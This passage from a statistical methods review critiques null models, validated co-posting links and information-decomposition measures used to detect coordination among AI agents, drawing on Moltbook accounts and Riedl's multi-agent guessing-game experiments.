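This model would be a poor choice for testing modularity on Moltbook. In the ten-forum example, each agent would have a 10 per cent chance of posting in each forum, so on average 35 per cent of agents would post nowhere, 39 per cent in one forum and 26 per cent in several. Agents that post in several forums would connect the cliques and lower the modularity. The test would then reject the null model merely because every real agent posts in exactly one forum, a problem the exact shuffle does not have.

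### Statistically validated links

Instead of testing the whole network, a researcher can test each pair of agents and keep a link only if the two share more forums than chance would explain. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, call the surviving links statistically validated. Their basic test assumes that each agent picks its forums at random from N equally popular ones. If agent A posts in n_A forums and agent B in n_B, the probability that they share exactly X is given by the hypergeometric distribution:

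P(X) = C(n_A, X) × C(N − n_A, n_B − X) / C(N, n_B),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose there are 200 forums, and two agents each post in six of them and share four. By chance they would share 0.18 on average. The probability of sharing at least four is

p = [C(6, 4) × C(194, 2) + C(6, 5) × 194 + 1] / C(200, 6) ≈ 0.0000034.

This looks conclusive only for a single pair chosen in advance. The 1,191 agents form 708,645 pairs, and if every agent posted in six random forums, about 2.4 pairs would share four or more by chance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00000007, so this pair's overlap is not significant. If the two agents shared five forums, p would be about 0.000000014 and the overlap would be significant. Under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sharing four would be enough if at least 49 pairs had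 p-values as small as the one for four shared forums.

Tumminello and colleagues also checked the method on shuffled data from genomes, shares and films. After they randomly rewired the original tables, no links survived the Bonferroni correction in any of the three. In the unshuffled film data, where two films were linked if they shared an actor, only 1 per cent of the 2.9 million links survived. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) recommends using links that survive the correction to find the cores of communities.

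The assumption that all forums are equally popular is a weakness, because two agents that share the four most popular forums are less remarkable than two that share four obscure ones. Tumminello and colleagues dealt with this in their genome data by testing separately within sets of equally common items. In *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, Catalano and Mantegna (2026) measured how much the assumption matters by counting the links each method validated, using the exact shuffle as their benchmark.

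| Data | Unevenness of group sizes | Exact shuffle | Bipartite configuration model | Hypergeometric test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients linked by recipes | 0.02 | 373 | 228 | 293 |
| Countries linked by exports | 0.26 | 672 | 291 | 1,532 |
| Organisms linked by gene families | 0.87 | 882 | 604 | 2,067 |

Unevenness here is the variance of the group sizes divided by the square of their mean. When groups were uneven, the hypergeometric test validated hundreds of links that the exact shuffle did not. The configuration model validated only links that the exact shuffle also validated, but it missed many of them.

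Based on its numbers of agents and links, Moltbook has an unevenness of more than 300, mainly because of m/general, so researchers should at least remove that forum before using the hypergeometric test. The exact shuffle would be safer but takes much more computation, since a Bonferroni correction for 708,645 pairs requires at least 14 million shuffled tables.

These tests can reveal little about agents that post in only one forum. In the hypergeometric example, two agents that each post only once, in the same forum, have a p-value of 1/200, which is too high to pass the corrected threshold. A validated network would leave out most of Moltbook's agents, whether or not they were coordinated.

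### Fourteen accounts promoting one cryptocurrency

Price and colleagues found one group that is more likely than most to be coordinated. Among the 100 agents with the highest strength, 14 formed a near-clique, and all 14 promoted the cryptocurrency Nano (XNO). They had names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot and posted in a narrow set of cryptocurrency forums.

Membership of the top 100 means that these accounts posted in more forums than nearly all other agents, so a pairwise test could be informative. The paper does not list each account's forums. If two of them used the same five forums out of 200, and no others, the hypergeometric p-value would be about 4 in 10 billion, well below the corrected threshold. This would make chance an implausible explanation, but the accounts could still have a common owner, common instructions or merely a common interest. Each explanation makes different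 predictions:

| Evidence | Common control | Common instructions | Common interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Similar, or deliberately varied | Phrases that match a shared file | Same subject in different words |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop and return together | Similar routines on separate schedules | No close match, apart from reactions to the same news |
| Response to change | All change when the owner decides | All change after the file does | Each changes separately |
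| Ownership | Same person or organisation | Usually different owners | Different owners |

Shared instructions are a plausible explanation because agents routinely follow a checklist on Moltbook's server. They do this every four or more hours, according to the setup text that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced the phrase "my human" to the site's guide for agents. The phrase appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before a 44-hour shutdown in early February. Thousands of agents with different owners can therefore write alike. The Nano accounts could also have followed a file that supporters of the currency passed around. Finding such a file, and seeing the accounts' behaviour change after someone edited it, would be good evidence for this explanation.

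Timing is often better evidence than wording that one operator controls several accounts. Li studied four accounts that wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the data. When more than one of them commented on a post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of their comments with usable timestamps came on a single day. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Li suggests that the operator may have used many different prompts, though there could also have been several operators. Independent programs that watch for new posts might also comment seconds apart, so the accounts' shared burst of activity followed by near-silence is stronger evidence of common control than the short gaps alone.

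The shutdown offers another check. According to Li, Moltbook reset every agent's login credentials, and owners had to reconnect their agents. If the 14 Nano accounts were active before the shutdown and all returned within a few minutes of each other, while other cryptocurrency accounts returned over several days, a common owner would be the most likely explanation.

Public ownership records are of limited help in identifying agents under common control. Agents can be linked to an owner's account on X, but Mukherjee and colleagues found 2,328 agents linked to the account of Moltbook's founder and no more than four linked to any other. They attribute the founder's total to agents he created for maintenance and testing. Agents linked to different accounts may still be controlled by the same person, because one person can have several accounts. Moltbook's private login records would be more direct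 evidence.

A researcher could test whether a shared interest in cryptocurrency explains the group by shuffling forums only among agents that write about it, then checking whether the 14 accounts share more forums than they do in the shuffled data. The test should not reuse the posts that revealed the group, since that would be double dipping. The accounts' comments would be better, because Price and colleagues did not use them to build the co-posting network.

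## Coordination among agents tested by shuffling their histories

In a laboratory game, researchers can control who owns an agent, what instructions it follows and what it sees, which they cannot do on Moltbook. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents play a guessing game without communicating, then tested whether each group was more than a set of agents reacting to the same signal.

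### The game and the three prompts

In each round, ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. All the agents then receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", and try again. They do not see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

In a 2026 summary of the paper, Riedl gives the example of a target sum of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the sum is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all react the same way can alternate between these two guesses forever. To reach 55, some have to guess higher than others.

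Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- **Plain:** the rules, with advice to guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback has left open (binary search).
- **Persona:** the same text, preceded by a description of a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** the persona prompt, with an added instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

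The success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so any effect has to be found in how the agents behaved. The agents are coordinating if one keeps guessing low and others make up the difference. If all ten lower their guesses after being told "too high", their guesses will rise and fall together, but this does not show coordination, because ten people in separate rooms who heard the same announcement would do the same.

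### Information that only the whole group provides

Riedl's tests use mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. Li and colleagues used the same measure to compare groupings of features. Synergy is information about a target that several variables provide together but none provides alone. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the target is 1 if exactly one of two tossed coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone provides any information about the target, but the two together determine it, so the whole bit is synergy. Redundancy is information that each variable provides on its own. If two coins always match and the target copies them, each coin provides 1 bit, and both together still provide only 1 bit.

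Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The information X₁ alone gives about Y is the redundant part plus the part unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so the researcher has to define one of the parts separately. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

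The amount of synergy depends on how it is defined. If the target is 1 only when both coins land heads, the coins together provide 0.81 bits about the target, and each alone provides 0.31. The common definition gives a synergy of 0.50 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through another definition that gives a synergy of 0.31 bits for the same coins.

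### Three measures

Riedl subtracted a tenth of the target from every guess, so a positive value means the agent contributed more than an equal share. X_k,t is this value for agent k in round t, and V_t, the sum over all ten agents, is the group's error. Riedl then reduced each variable to two values, low and high.

The first measure is the practical criterion, which comes from a theory of emergence by Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*:

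S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1).

S is how well the group's error predicts its next error, minus the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts that next error. If S is positive, the group's error contains information about the future that isn't in any single agent's guess. According to the 2021 review *Greater than the parts*, this holds under any definition of redundancy.

A negative S does not rule out synergy, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times. If the group's error and every agent's guess carried the same 0.1 bits, S would be 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.9, which could mask a good deal of synergy. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) proposes corrections for this double-counting.

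The second measure, emergence capacity, looks at pairs of agents. It is the synergistic part of

I(X_i,t, X_j,t; (X_i,t+1, X_j,t+1)),

the information that two agents' current guesses provide about both of their next guesses. A group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.

The third measure looks at triplets:

I₃ = I(X_i,t, X_j,t, X_k,t; V_t+1)

G₃ = I₃ − the highest value for any two of the three agents.

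I₃ measures how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and G₃ measures how much the third agent adds to the best pair. When computed from raw frequencies, G₃ can never be negative, because adding a variable never reduces mutual information. A positive G₃ therefore means little without a null model. G₃ can also include information that the third agent provides on its own, so it doesn't measure synergy alone.

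### What each shuffle changes

A game's history can be written as a table with one row for each round and one column for each agent. The row shuffle reassigns the guesses in each round among the agents. If agents A, B and C guess 4, 6 and 8, the shuffle might give 8 to A, 4 to B and 6 to C. The group's error in each round stays the same, but a role such as "always guesses low" disappears because no agent keeps its own history.

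The paper describes the second shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, it shifts columns in time, which preserves each agent's history but breaks the alignment between agents, so A's guess in round 3 might sit beside B's guess in round 7. According to the appendix, it cuts the table into blocks of consecutive rounds and shuffles the blocks. With blocks of two rounds, the order 1-2-3-4-5-6 might become 5-6-1-2-3-4. Each guess stays beside the other agents' guesses from the same round, so this version mainly tests whether the order of the rounds matters.

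| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Row shuffle | The guesses in each round, their sum and the order of the rounds | Each agent's identity and history |
| Separate time shift for each agent | Each agent's history, except where the ends join | The alignment between agents and the sum in each round |
| Block shuffle | The guesses in each round and the step between the two rounds of a block | The steps between blocks and any longer trend |

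Riedl also repeated the block shuffle after removing each agent's linear trend. A second check used simulated agents that follow binary search exactly and don't coordinate. Because these agents are identical, they oscillate, and they succeed only when the target is divisible by the group size. Riedl subtracted their behaviour from the real guesses and repeated the test on what remained. This removes the simplest reaction to the feedback, but the simulated agents lack the random variation of real ones.

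### How separate agents can appear synergistic

Autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its own past, can produce false synergy in the pairwise measure. Suppose two agents play in different games, and each repeats its previous choice of high or low 80 per cent of the time. Each agent's current choice provides 0.28 bits about the pair's next choices, and the two together provide 0.56 bits. Neither agent affects the other, so all this information should count as unique to one agent or the other. But the common definition of redundancy compares only amounts. Because both agents provide 0.28 bits, it counts 0.28 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.28 bits of "synergy". The definition in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result in this case.

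The block shuffle would not prevent this mistake. Shuffling blocks of two rounds breaks about half of the links between consecutive rounds, so in the shuffled data the agents repeat themselves only 65 per cent of the time. The false synergy there falls to 0.07 bits, and with enough rounds the real pair would look significantly synergistic. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the common definition can find redundancy between unrelated sources. They recommend trying any analysis on artificial data with known answers, including a case where each source has only unique information.

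Small samples also create false synergy. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of neurons, including pairs that responded at random regardless of the stimulus. Chance patterns made the neurons look informative and inflated synergy much more than redundancy, because synergy depends on a joint table with more cells to fill.

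A standard approximation for the false information between two unrelated variables is

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where a and b are the numbers of values the variables can take and N is the number of observations. In the pairwise measure, both the current and the next guesses have four combinations. With 20 observed steps, two agents guessing at random would appear to provide about 0.32 bits together and 0.11 bits each, leaving roughly 0.2 bits of false synergy. Riedl used estimators that reduce this bias, and the shuffled data contain much of the same bias because they have the same number of rounds.

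Bias lowers the practical criterion's score, S, instead of raising it, because the formula subtracts ten inflated terms from a single inflated term. With 20 steps, S would be about 0.32 bits too low. Riedl corrected for this by subtracting the median score of the shuffled copies. This is sensible, but the theory's guarantee applies when S is above zero, not when it is above the shuffled median. One corrected score was 4.9, although S cannot exceed 1 bit when V has only two values. The median for that group's shuffled copies must therefore have been about −3.9 or lower, and most of the 4.9 comes from subtracting that negative median.

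### Results by condition

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, corrected: p-value for the condition | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Pairwise synergy: groups with p below 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy with more conservative estimates | 22% | 26% | 12% |

The agents told to complement each other had the weakest evidence of synergy. When Riedl divided the data into three values instead of two, the corrected pairwise test for the theory-of-mind groups gave a p-value of 0.991. Riedl's summary nevertheless describes their emergence capacity as significantly elevated, which these figures do not support.

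The theory-of-mind groups had higher I₃ than both other conditions (p < 0.001 for each). Three agents' guesses therefore predicted the group's next error better, though G₃ was lower than in the plain condition. This suggests that the prompt made agents more aligned, not more synergistic. The effect was also weak in individual groups. Only about 2 per cent of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups, or 12, had a significant I₃. Even if all 12 were in the theory-of-mind condition, they would make up 6 per cent of its groups, barely more than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

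Riedl checked whether agents had distinct roles by testing whether a statistical model fitted the guesses better when each agent had its own average level or its own trend. Personas increased the number of groups with such differences, and the theory-of-mind prompt increased it further. But agents can differ without responding to each other, since an agent with a cautious persona might guess low in any group.

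G₃ was significant more often against the block shuffle than against the row shuffle. Riedl interprets this as evidence that synergy depends on lasting identities. The result seems to be evidence against this, because the row shuffle destroys identities, yet the row-shuffled data were harder to distinguish from the real data. The order of the rounds may affect G₃ more than which agent made which guess.

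The combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success (p = 0.014), but neither did by itself. Riedl estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to 7.

### Few significant groups but a tiny combined p-value

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. But when Riedl combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, he got an overall p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

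Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

F = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

If the null model is right for every group and the groups are independent, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a geometric mean of about 0.37, and F follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per group. For 600 groups, F then averages 1,200. A combined p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires an F of about 1,650, or a geometric mean of about 0.25. Riedl also reports combined p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ for each condition separately, which requires a geometric mean below about 0.18 because each condition has 200 groups.

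A p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable for one group, but the p-values of hundreds of groups should not cluster around it. With so few p-values below 0.05, most of the others must lie in the middle of the range. If they were spread evenly from 0.05 upward, they would have to stop at about 0.6 to give the overall result and at about 0.4 to give the result in each condition. This is consistent with the appendix, where at least three quarters of the groups scored above the median of their shuffled copies.

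A null model that is slightly wrong in every group could have this effect. In every game, the group's total responds to the feedback, and the block shuffle breaks half of those steps. This could shift nearly all the real scores in the same direction relative to their shuffled copies. Fisher's method then adds hundreds of small discrepancies into an overwhelming total.

But a shift alone does not explain both results. If the scores had a normal distribution, a shift large enough to explain the combined result would give about 10 per cent of groups a p-value below 0.05. Both results would fit if the real scores averaged 0.55 null standard deviations above the null mean but varied only 0.6 times as much as the null scores. The null model's mean would then be too low and its spread too wide.

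Weak but real synergy in every group could also shift the scores. Fisher's test rejects the hypothesis that the null model is right for all 600 groups, but it cannot distinguish synergy from a flaw in the null model.

An error in the calculation is another possibility, because the r/B formula that Phipson and Smyth warned against can give p-values of exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one zero would make the combined p-value zero whatever the other p-values were. With 200 shuffles for each of 600 groups, the chance of at least one zero would be about 95 per cent even if the null model were right. But the same test gave a combined p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ when Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, and a nonzero result would be unlikely if individual p-values could be zero.

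Short games probably explain some of the shortage of small p-values. A game of six rounds has three blocks, which can be arranged in only six ways, so its p-value can hardly fall below 1/6. This limit would make the combined result less significant. A histogram of the 600 p-values would help to check whether the null model is right, as would running the test on simulated agents that react to feedback but do not coordinate. If the model is right, the simulated agents' p-values should be spread evenly.

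### Dependence caused by a shared signal

A group can also have a positive S just because all its members receive the same feedback. For example, in round 1 of many hypothetical games, the ten agents' deviations are independent and normally distributed around zero. In round 2, after the feedback, every agent moves so far that a total above the target is always followed by one below it, and vice versa.

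Whether the first total was too high predicts the second perfectly, which provides 1 bit of information. Each agent's deviation has the same sign as the total's only 60 per cent of the time, which provides 0.03 bits. S is therefore 1 − 10 × 0.03, or about 0.7 bits, even though no agent has taken any other into account.

The formula is correct here, because the total carries information that no single guess carries. But the experimenter's program added up the guesses and sent the total to every agent, so the agents did not have to coordinate. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system of ones and zeros tends to keep its parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) although its parts do not interact.

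Shuffling cannot distinguish coordination from shared feedback, because shifting each agent's history by a different amount would break the alignment between agents in either case. A better control would replay the recorded feedback from a real game to ten new agents, whose guesses could not affect it. If they showed as much synergy as a real group, reactions to the shared feedback would be enough to explain the synergy.

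### What randomised prompts add

Comparing randomly assigned prompts can show what causes a difference, which shuffling the record of a finished game cannot do. I₃ was higher with the theory-of-mind prompt. A problem that affects all three conditions equally, such as biased estimates or a common reaction to feedback, cannot explain that difference, so the prompt must have changed something.

The prompt may have changed each agent separately, though. An agent told to think about others might make smaller or steadier adjustments, which would make the group more predictable even if no agent responded to another's role. Replaying recorded feedback under each prompt would help test this. If the prompt raised I₃ only in live games, its effect would depend on the agents influencing each other.

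A test also needs a positive control, a case where coordination is known to matter. *PACE* (2026) describes one where five agents choose among four candidates. Each agent sees only part of the evidence, and in every partial view a decoy leads by 6 points. When the evidence is combined, the correct candidate wins 38 points to 32, so the agents must pool their evidence to find it. For the guessing game, a researcher could script agents with fixed, complementary roles and check that Riedl's measures detect them.

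### Other models and human groups

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The three percentages in each cell are for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts, and the p-values are from Fisher's method.

| Model | Groups that succeeded | Groups with differentiated agents | Practical criterion | I₃ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% | 1.000 | Below 0.001 | 1.000 |
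| Llama-3.1-70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% | 0.015 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% | 0.662 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% | 0.0002 | 1.000 | Below 0.001 |

Agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, were highly differentiated but rarely succeeded, so differences between agents are poor evidence of useful coordination. Their groups mostly oscillated. About 3.3 per cent of the groups had p-values below 0.05 on the practical criterion, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1.000 for Llama-3.1-8B and less than 10⁻¹⁶ for GPT-4.1. The two sets of p-values must therefore have differed mainly above 0.05.

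Qwen3 often got stuck in long loops of reasoning when the feedback seemed inconsistent. Riedl fixed this by telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. Qwen3 then had by far the strongest evidence of pairwise synergy, with p-values below 10⁻⁹ in all three conditions. But repeating a guess creates autocorrelation, which can raise the synergy measure even for agents that never interact.

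Coordination is easier to see in human groups. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared language models with people in the same kind of game, in groups of 2 to 17. In games where the feedback included the size of the error, 19 per cent of people in the largest groups never changed their guess, compared with 4 per cent in the smallest. No agent in any of the model groups kept the same guess throughout. When some players don't change their guesses, the others can correct the total more easily.

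The model groups also overreacted, correcting by 1.39 times the error on average, while human groups corrected by 0.77 times. After an error of 20, a typical model group would overshoot by about 8, and a typical human group would stop about 5 short. These measures don't require entropy estimates, but their results can also be explained in other ways. For example, a person may keep the same guess because of inattention.

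### Whether claims of emergence need information decomposition

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely for their claims to be compared or disputed. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. They apply this criterion to parts of a language model, groups of agents, and people working with AI.

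Riedl and Rosas discuss several objections, including that simpler measures, such as mutual information, are good enough. They do not want to replace these measures, but point out that mutual information alone cannot distinguish agents who all know the same thing from agents whose knowledge has to be combined. Other researchers prefer O-information, a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy, which takes less computation. Riedl and Rosas accept it as an estimator but say that its results still have to be interpreted in terms of redundancy and synergy.

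Another objection is that language models, groups of agents and human–AI teams work too differently to share one theory. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is a question for experiments, and they offer predictions that could be proved wrong. For example, text that requires a model to reason about other people's beliefs should raise synergy only in the model's most synergistic parts.

More seriously, researchers have not agreed on a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible, and that no definition is best for every purpose. Two researchers using different definitions can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data. A full decomposition is also intractable for six or more variables, so studies of ten agents have to use pairs or triplets. If the group's next error depended on whether an odd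 or even number of four agents guessed high, no pair or triplet would provide any information about it.

Even a reliable finding of synergy would not show what produced the agents' behaviour. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out shared cues, autocorrelation and small-sample bias, and to state what each null model preserves and destroys. They also cite Riedl's experiment as confirming emergence, although the main text and appendix of Riedl's paper describe different versions of the second shuffle.
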